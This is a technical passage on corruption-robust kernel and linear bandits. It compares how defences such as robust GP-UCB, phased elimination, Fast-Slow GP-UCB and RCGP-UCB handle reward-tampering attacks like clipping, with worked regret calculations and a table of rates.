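For linear bandits, later work has removed the extra factor of √d. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives d√T + dC as the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, and credits a 2022 algorithm with achieving it. For Gaussian processes, an earlier version of the elimination paper by Bogunovic and colleagues describes improving the C · γ_T^(3/2) term as perhaps the most immediate open question.

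Part of that gap seems to come from the proof, which allows for an attacker who spends the whole budget C on every input at once, although an attacker has only C in total. The shift at x is the sum, over all readings, of the corruption times the GP's remaining covariance between x and the queried input, divided by λ. That covariance is at most the product of the uncertainties at the two inputs, so the shift is at most (C/λ) · σ(x) · σ_max, where σ_max is the largest of these uncertainties. By the end of an epoch, every such uncertainty is at most of order √(γ_T/l_h), so the shift is at most of order Cγ_T/l_h. An epoch has at most about 3l_h queries, so a learner that allowed only for this smaller shift should have a corruption term of order C · γ_T, again up to logarithmic factors. For the linear kernel this gives C · d, in line with the later result.

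Bogunovic and colleagues also tried a shortcut that approximates f by a linear function of many features and applies an existing defence for linear bandits. It matches their main result for the squared exponential kernel but is worse for Matérn kernels, which require more than γ_T features. With two weights and ν = 5/2, the shortcut's corruption term grows like C · T^0.6, compared with C · T^0.43 for the main result.

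### Tests against clipping and four other attacks

In the 50,000-round tests of 2022, clipping made ordinary GP-UCB's regret grow linearly on the 100-point grid but not on the robot task. Bogunovic and colleagues ran the same tests on both robust learners, with ten trials per setting. The five attacks were clipping with a margin of 0.5, aggressive subtraction, two that push the rewards of the best three or the best five remaining inputs down to −1, and one that flips the sign of every reward.

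Both robust learners withstood all five attacks on both functions, with budgets of 50 and 100. The sign flip also failed against ordinary GP-UCB. Phased elimination had only one input left by the end of its thirteenth epoch.

Neither robust learner used the band its theory prescribes. Bogunovic and colleagues found the widening for phased elimination overly conservative and replaced it with b · C/√u_h, where b = 0.1, and they used b · C/√λ for robust GP-UCB. With a budget of 50 and an epoch of 100 queries, phased elimination therefore added only 0.5 to a weight of 4. Its protection must have come almost entirely from its epochs and repeated queries. The tests also set ψ = 0.5, so the learner queried every planned input at least half as many times as the epoch's nominal length.

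Setting b = 0.1 in robust GP-UCB gives up the formal guarantee but is less risky than it looks. With λ = 1 and C = 100, it adds 10 to the weight. That is exactly the √(sC) needed when alterations are no larger than s = 1, as in aggressive subtraction on the grid. With C = 50, it adds 5, less than the 7.1 the formula requires. On the robot task, aggressive subtraction lowered readings by 3, so with C = 100 the formula would require adding about 17.

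A rough calculation shows why the added weight defeats clipping on the grid, where the inputs are nearly unrelated. After n queries of a clipped input, the learner's uncertainty there is about 1/√(n + 1). GP-UCB's weight reached about 1.6 by the end of the search, so a margin of 0.5 outweighs the exploration bonus after about 10 queries. Robust GP-UCB with C = 50 had a weight of about 6.6, so the same margin takes about 175 queries. If the attacker must lower each of these readings by 1, it uses about 10 units of its budget before ordinary GP-UCB stops querying the input, but it runs out of budget long before the robust version stops.

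The same numbers may help explain why clipping failed against ordinary GP-UCB on the robot task. Bogunovic and colleagues let all their learners explore more on that task, and GP-UCB's exploration weight rose to about 6.6, the same as the defended learner's on the grid. Attacks that pushed rewards down to −1 could still succeed, because only a few readings that low are enough to turn the learner away.

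Robust GP-UCB usually had lower regret than phased elimination, despite its weaker guarantee. Bogunovic and colleagues suggest that the analysis of robust GP-UCB may be loose, or that the constants favour it at this horizon. The first explanation is plausible because the proof does not account for the benefit of repeated queries, and a learner that makes 50,000 queries on a set of 100 inputs has to repeat them. The test settings also made phased elimination explore heavily. In an epoch with l_h = 64 on the grid, before it had discarded many inputs, it would select about 32 inputs and query each 32 times, for a total of about 1,024 queries, many of them at poor inputs.

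An attacker might do better by saving the budget until the learner has begun to narrow its search. Bogunovic and colleagues tested this by delaying the attack on phased elimination until the algorithm had discarded its first input, and the attack on robust GP-UCB until its band had ruled one out. Both defences still worked, except that phased elimination finished on a slightly suboptimal input in two trials on the robot task, with a budget of 100 and an attack on the best five inputs.

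Apart from this delay, the attacks were not adapted to the defences. A clipping attacker who knew that the learner used a wide band would probably choose a margin larger than 0.5 to make the learner give up sooner. But each false reading would then use more of the attacker's budget, and the flat top would be larger. The tests do not show which effect would be stronger, or how the defences perform on a continuous domain, where robust GP-UCB may never query the same input twice.

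### Why Han and Scarlett found a smaller effect

Han and Scarlett also tested a defended version of GP-UCB, which helped much less. They added a constant C of 0.5, 2 or 8 to the exploration parameter and set the model's noise variance to 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They tested all nine combinations on a single one-dimensional function, Levy1D, running 13,590 searches in total.

A larger constant slightly lowered the attacks' success rate and slightly increased the amount of tampering they needed. A higher noise variance also increased the tampering needed, and it worked considerably better against smooth bumps and blocks than against clipping and aggressive subtraction. Han and Scarlett's explanation is that bumps and blocks change the function in only a few places, so a model with a high noise variance can more easily treat the false readings as noise. Clipping and aggressive subtraction change the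 function over most of the domain, so the false readings reinforce one another.

The widening in this test was much weaker than in the theory. Han and Scarlett multiply the uncertainty by √β_t, with β_t = 0.5 · ln(2t) + C, so C is under the square root. After 100 rounds, C = 8 raises the weight from about 1.6 to 3.3. The 2020 rule would add C/√λ outside the root, which would raise the weight to 9.6 with λ = 1, or to over 80 with λ = 0.01. The number of queries to bad inputs grows roughly with the square of the weight, so an attack on the strongest setting in the test would need about four times as much tampering. For the robust learner on the grid, the increase was at least 16-fold.

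The horizon was also 500 times shorter, which leaves a cautious learner little time to use what it learns. If the learner explores widely for 100 rounds, it visits the target region less often and the attack's success rate falls, but the learner's regret may be no lower. Han and Scarlett measured the success rate but not the regret, so their results do not show whether the defended learner found better inputs.

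Most importantly, the attacker in Han and Scarlett's test had no budget limit. Both defences work by exhausting the attacker's budget, after which the learner receives true readings and can correct its mistakes. The constant C in that test was a setting of the learner and did not limit the attacker, who could falsify readings until the last round. Against such an attacker, a wider band can force more tampering but cannot reveal the true optimum.

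## Defences when the budget is unknown or the attacker is of another kind

Robust GP-UCB and phased elimination both need an upper limit on the attacker's budget C, and a service that has never detected an attack has little basis for choosing one. The guarantee fails if the limit is too low, and the learner wastes queries if it is too high. Other defences need no such limit, but most of them make other assumptions about the attacker, which a clipping attacker does not have to satisfy.

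### Random choices that the attacker cannot see

In 2020, Bogunovic and colleagues proposed Fast-Slow GP-UCB for a learner that is given C but not told whether there is an attack. The learner runs two copies of GP-UCB, each with its own readings. In every round it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The fast copy has an ordinary confidence band, but it scores each input by the lower of the two copies' upper confidence bounds, so it never queries an input that the slow copy has ruled out.

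The slow copy is hard to mislead because it receives few of the false readings. The attacker in this model must choose the corruptions before the learner draws a copy, so a budget of C adds, on average, at most one unit of corruption to the slow copy's readings. If f and each corruption lie between −1 and 1, that copy's total corruption is at most 3 + ln(5/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ/5. For δ = 0.05, the slow copy has to allow for only 7.6 units, however large C is. If the fast copy's band ever lies entirely below the slow copy's band at some input, someone has almost certainly tampered with the readings, and the learner switches to robust GP-UCB. If nobody tampers, the learner's regret is of the same order as GP-UCB's.

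A second version does not need to know C. It runs about log₂ T copies and uses copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Copies with 2^ℓ ≥ C are robust for the same reason as the slow copy, and when a copy rules out an input, every copy used more often drops it too. Over 10,000 rounds, it runs 14 copies. With C = 100, the first robust copy is the seventh, which the learner uses only about 78 times. Under attack, the regret of both versions is at most of order C · γ_T √T, up to logarithmic factors. For two weights and ν = 5/2, this bound exceeds T = 10,000 once C is above about 7, ignoring constants.

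An attacker who sees each query can get around the randomization. Suppose C = 100 and the slow copy is about to query x = 0.8 in the two-hill example, where the attacker wants to lower the reading from 1 to 0.5. An attacker who cannot see the draw uses 0.5 units in every round, so the budget lasts 200 rounds, and the learner uses the slow copy in only about two of them. An attacker who sees the queries can corrupt only the slow copy's rounds. Sixteen false readings then put 8 units of corruption into the slow copy's data, more than it allows for, and use only 8 of the attacker's 100 units.

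In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) call the two ways of counting the budget the weak and strong measures. The weak measure adds up the largest alteration planned for each round, and the strong measure adds up only the alterations the attacker carries out. In the two-hill example, clipping for 10,000 rounds with a margin of 0.1 uses about 10 units by the strong measure and 5,000 by the weak one. The guarantee of Fast-Slow GP-UCB uses the weak measure, so it covers clipping, but the bound is useless at C = 5,000.

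### Low regret makes a learner vulnerable

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how well a learner can do with neither the randomization nor knowledge of C. If the learner's regret is at most R_T when nobody tampers, an attacker who sees its actions and has a budget of about R_T can make its regret grow linearly. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* proves a similar result without a linear model.

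The two-hill example shows why. Suppose the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds would be at most 100 if the clipped function with Δ = 0.1 were the true objective. Each query to the flat top adds 0.1 to that regret, so the learner makes at most 1,000 of them. An attacker who clips the real objective therefore needs at most 500 units of budget. The learner's other queries, of which there are at least 9,000, each lose at least 0.4 under the real objective, or at least 3,600 in total. This is Theorem 1 with the crude count R_T/Δ in place of N_0.

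This argument does not apply to a learner that knows C, but only because that learner accepts more regret when nobody tampers. If the clipped function were the true one, robust GP-UCB would still keep returning to the flat top until a budget of C could no longer explain the low readings there. Choosing the assumed budget therefore means choosing how much extra regret to accept without tampering. For linear bandits, the algorithm of He and colleagues achieves the optimal rate of d√T + dC if it knows C. If it does not, it can assume a budget of √T and keep its regret near d√T whenever the true budget is smaller. No learner with near-optimal regret without tampering can tolerate a budget much larger than √T.

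*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with a finite set of arms, a learner whose regret bound has the form T^α + C^β must have β of at least 1/α, where T is the number of rounds and C is the attacker's budget. Over a million rounds, a learner with α = 1/2 can tolerate a budget of order 1,000. One with α = 3/4 might tolerate about 31,600, but its bound also allows regret of about 31,600 when nobody tampers. An attacker who cannot see the chosen arm is much weaker, because forcing linear regret on the best learners then takes a budget proportional to T.

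The argument should also apply to Matérn kernels, since it does not depend on a linear model, as long as the true and false objectives both have norm at most B. For two weights, ν = 5/2 and T = 10,000, the best possible regret without tampering is about 370, ignoring constants. An attacker who observes the learner's actions and has a budget of that order could then defeat any learner that achieves this rate without knowing C.

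### Lipschitz learners

A Lipschitz learner uses no kernel and assumes only a limit on how steeply f can change. Clipping keeps the function within that limit, because capping a function never makes it steeper. In the two-hill example, the slope is at most 5 both before and after clipping, so the clipped function satisfies the learner's assumption exactly, despite its kinks. Only a jump at the region's border would violate it.

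For a known budget, *Robust Lipschitz Bandits* modifies an existing method called the zooming algorithm. The learner keeps a list of active inputs and surrounds each with a ball of radius

r = √((4 ln T + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n) + C/n

where n is the number of queries to that input. It queries the active input with the highest sum of average reading and 2r. As n grows the ball shrinks, and when the balls no longer cover the domain, the learner activates a new input in the gap. Promising areas thus receive a finer grid. Because the learner returns to the same inputs, it can use the small allowance C/n, which GP-UCB cannot safely do.

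The regret depends on the zooming dimension z, which measures how fast the number of balls needed to cover the near-optimal inputs grows as the balls shrink. For a smooth, rounded peak in two dimensions, z = 1, and the regret is of order T^(2/3) + √(CT), up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the second term in the worst case, even if it is given C.

When C is unknown, a second bandit algorithm can choose the budget that the zooming algorithm assumes, and learn from the rewards which choice works best. With one such algorithm, called CORRAL, the expected regret in d dimensions is at most of order

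(C^(1/(d+1)) + 1) · T^((d+1)/(d+2))

For d = 2 this is T^(3/4) without tampering, and it reaches T when C is of order T^(3/4). The learner thus tolerates budgets up to about the size of its regret without tampering, which is the most the trade-off allows. The guarantee holds against an attacker who sees each query and alters readings differently at different inputs, so it covers clipping. However, the learner learns more slowly. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, while the zooming algorithm prepared for C = 0 would have regret of about 460, again ignoring constants.

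### A few readings of any size

The attacker of Ezzerg and colleagues, who may alter at most T_c readings but by any amount, also sees the query first. Their learner, RCGP-UCB, gives less weight to readings that lie far from an expected value g(x). In effect, it assigns each reading its own noise variance:

λ if |y − g(x)| ≤ L

λ · (1 + (|y − g(x)| − L)² / s²) otherwise

Here s sets how quickly trust in a reading declines as it moves beyond the limit L. A reading 10s beyond L counts as if it had about a hundred times the normal noise variance. A reading within the limit counts as in an ordinary Gaussian process, so without tampering the regret bound is the same as for GP-UCB.

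One version of the algorithm sets g to zero and makes L large enough to include every plausible value of f plus noise. It has sublinear regret with up to order T^(1/4) altered readings. The other version takes g from the predictions of a second model. This fits the data better but lets the attacker influence g, and the proven limit on altered readings drops to order T^(1/7).

Clipped readings keep their full weight because they are well below the limit L. If the learner in the two-hill example knows that |f| is at most 1 and allows 0.5 for noise, then L = 1.5, while the clipped readings are around 0.5. The version with a moving centre does no better, because the second model has learned from the same clipped readings and also predicts about 0.5 on the flat top. Down-weighting catches broken sensors and absurd ratings, but not an attacker who makes a good input look mediocre.

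That leaves the wider confidence band. The learner adds a multiple of √T_c to its exploration weight and then multiplies the result by

√(1 + (T_c/λ) · (1 + T_c/λ))

if k(x, x) = 1. If the learner knows T_c and the attacker clips no more readings than that, the guarantee covers clipping. But for the 40 clipped readings in the example and λ = 1, the factor is about 40, and the regret bound is far above 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. Ezzerg and colleagues think their proof is loose, and their tests support this, with about T^(1/3) altered readings.

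In those tests, however, the learner did not know T_c and estimated it by counting the readings outside the limits. Under clipping, this count would be zero as long as the limits span the objective's range, so the learner would add nothing to its band and behave like ordinary GP-UCB. None of the tests used clipping. One attacked the Forrester function. Another simulated crashes while tuning an image classifier and recorded each crashed run as −2, although accuracy lies between 0 and 1. The third inserted rewards of −1,000 into a spacecraft-landing task with 36 parameters. RCGP-UCB did better than GP-UCB in all three, but the corrupted readings were of kinds it can recognize.

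### Corruption that ignores the query

A bias that affects all inputs equally is easier to remove. In *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (Kirschner and Krause, 2021), each reading contains an unknown amount b_t that may change from round to round but does not depend on the chosen input. One motivating case is a detector in a laser experiment whose amplification needs repeated adjustment. The learner needs only differences between inputs to find the best one, and there are two ways to obtain them:

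- It queries two inputs in random order and subtracts one reading from the other.
- It picks one of the two inputs at random and records twice the reading for the first input, or minus twice the reading for the second.

The single reading is enough because its expected value is ½ · 2(f(x) + b_t) − ½ · 2(f(x') + b_t), which equals f(x) − f(x'). The bias b_t cancels on average and only adds noise. With this method, regret can stay sublinear even if someone shifts every reading by a constant amount, which makes the total corruption grow in proportion to T.

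The bias does not cancel under clipping, because the attacker subtracts 0.5 at x = 0.8 and nothing at x = 0.2, which changes the difference between the two hills from 0.4 to −0.1. Comparisons between two inputs on the flat top give zero. Kirschner and Krause point out that their model excludes attacks that depend on the action. The method could still help against an attacker who subtracts the same amount everywhere outside the target region, since comparisons between inputs outside the region would remain correct and the learner could find the best of those inputs. It would also help a film service that could hide its current setting from the fake accounts, but hiding the setting is difficult when it determines which films those accounts see.

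### Rewards that change every round

In an adversarial kernel bandit, the reward function f_t may change every round, as long as its norm is at most B. In May 2026, Iwazaki (*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits*) and Zhang, Scarlett and colleagues (*Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits*) independently found nearly the same algorithm. It draws each query from a probability distribution, estimates the whole reward function from the single reading, and shifts probability towards inputs with high estimated total reward. For Matérn kernels, its regret matches the best rate for a fixed objective, √(γ_T T), up to logarithmic factors.

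This guarantee measures regret against the best fixed input under the altered rewards, so it doesn't protect against all tampering. A clipping attacker in effect sets f_t = f̃ in every round. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the kinks in f̃ violate the norm condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover plain clipping. If the attacker smooths the kinks and the norm stays within B, the guarantee applies and helps the attacker. The best fixed input under f̃ is the target peak, so the learner reliably settles in the target region.

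Part of the result still holds for an attacker who fixes the corruptions before the draw. Switching from altered to true rewards changes the regret by at most twice the weak measure of the budget, C_∞. The learner's true regret is then at most of order √(γ_T T) + 2C_∞, and the learner doesn't need to know C_∞. For two weights, ν = 5/2, T = 10,000 and C_∞ = 10, this bound is about 390, while the bound for Fast-Slow GP-UCB exceeds T. The calculation requires every altered reward function to have norm at most B, and both papers assume noiseless readings. For clipping in the two-hill example, 2C_∞ is 10,000, so the bound is again useless.

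An attacker who sees each query before changing its reading can do more damage to such algorithms than one would expect from C_∞. Di and Gu explain, for linear bandits, that these algorithms divide each reading by the probability of the query. If the attacker waits until the algorithm draws an input that had probability 0.01 and lowers its reading by 0.5, the estimate for that round can fall by about 50.

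### The rates that kernel defences might reach

For finite and linear bandits, theorists have largely settled how much regret an action-observing attacker can cause when the learner knows C. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Best known regret | Lower bound due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated arms | √(KT) + KC | KC |
| Linear, d dimensions | d√T + dC | dC |
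| Lipschitz, zooming dimension z | T^((z+1)/(z+2)) + C^(1/(z+1)) · T^(z/(z+1)) | C^(1/(z+1)) · T^(z/(z+1)) |
| Matérn kernel | √(γ_T T) + C · γ_T^(3/2) | C^(ν/(d+ν)) · T^(d/(d+ν)) |

An attacker who sees the learner's query can do much more damage. With K arms, Wang and colleagues found that such an attacker can cause K times as much extra regret as one with the same budget who does not see the chosen arm. For linear bandits, Liu and colleagues reduced the corruption term to √d · C_∞ with a learner that randomizes its queries, and proved that no deterministic learner can do this. Di and Gu showed in 2026 that a learner can achieve a regret bound of d√T + dC even when the true rewards also change every round.

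In the first two rows, the corruption term is the budget C times the number of unknown quantities. The information gain γ_T plays a similar role for kernels, which suggests a target of C · γ_T. A tighter analysis of phased elimination might reach this order, and so might the method of He and colleagues. Their method weights each reading by min{1, α/u}, where u is the uncertainty at the queried input, so a false reading at a poorly known input cannot move the estimate far. Together, the false readings shift the estimate by at most αC times the current uncertainty, and setting α to about √d/C keeps this shift as small as the effect of ordinary noise. The lower weights slow learning, which adds regret of order dC. If the same calculation works with γ_T in place of d, the corruption term becomes C · γ_T, without the repeated queries that phased elimination needs.

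Such a bound would be consistent with Cai and Scarlett's lower bound for Matérn kernels, which is exactly a weighted geometric mean of √(γ_T T) and C · γ_T and so never exceeds the larger of the two. For two weights, ν = 5/2, C = 10 and T = 10,000, those terms are about 370 and 140, and the lower bound is 215. The corruption term for phased elimination is about 520, so a kernel defence that reached C · γ_T would reduce that term by almost three quarters.
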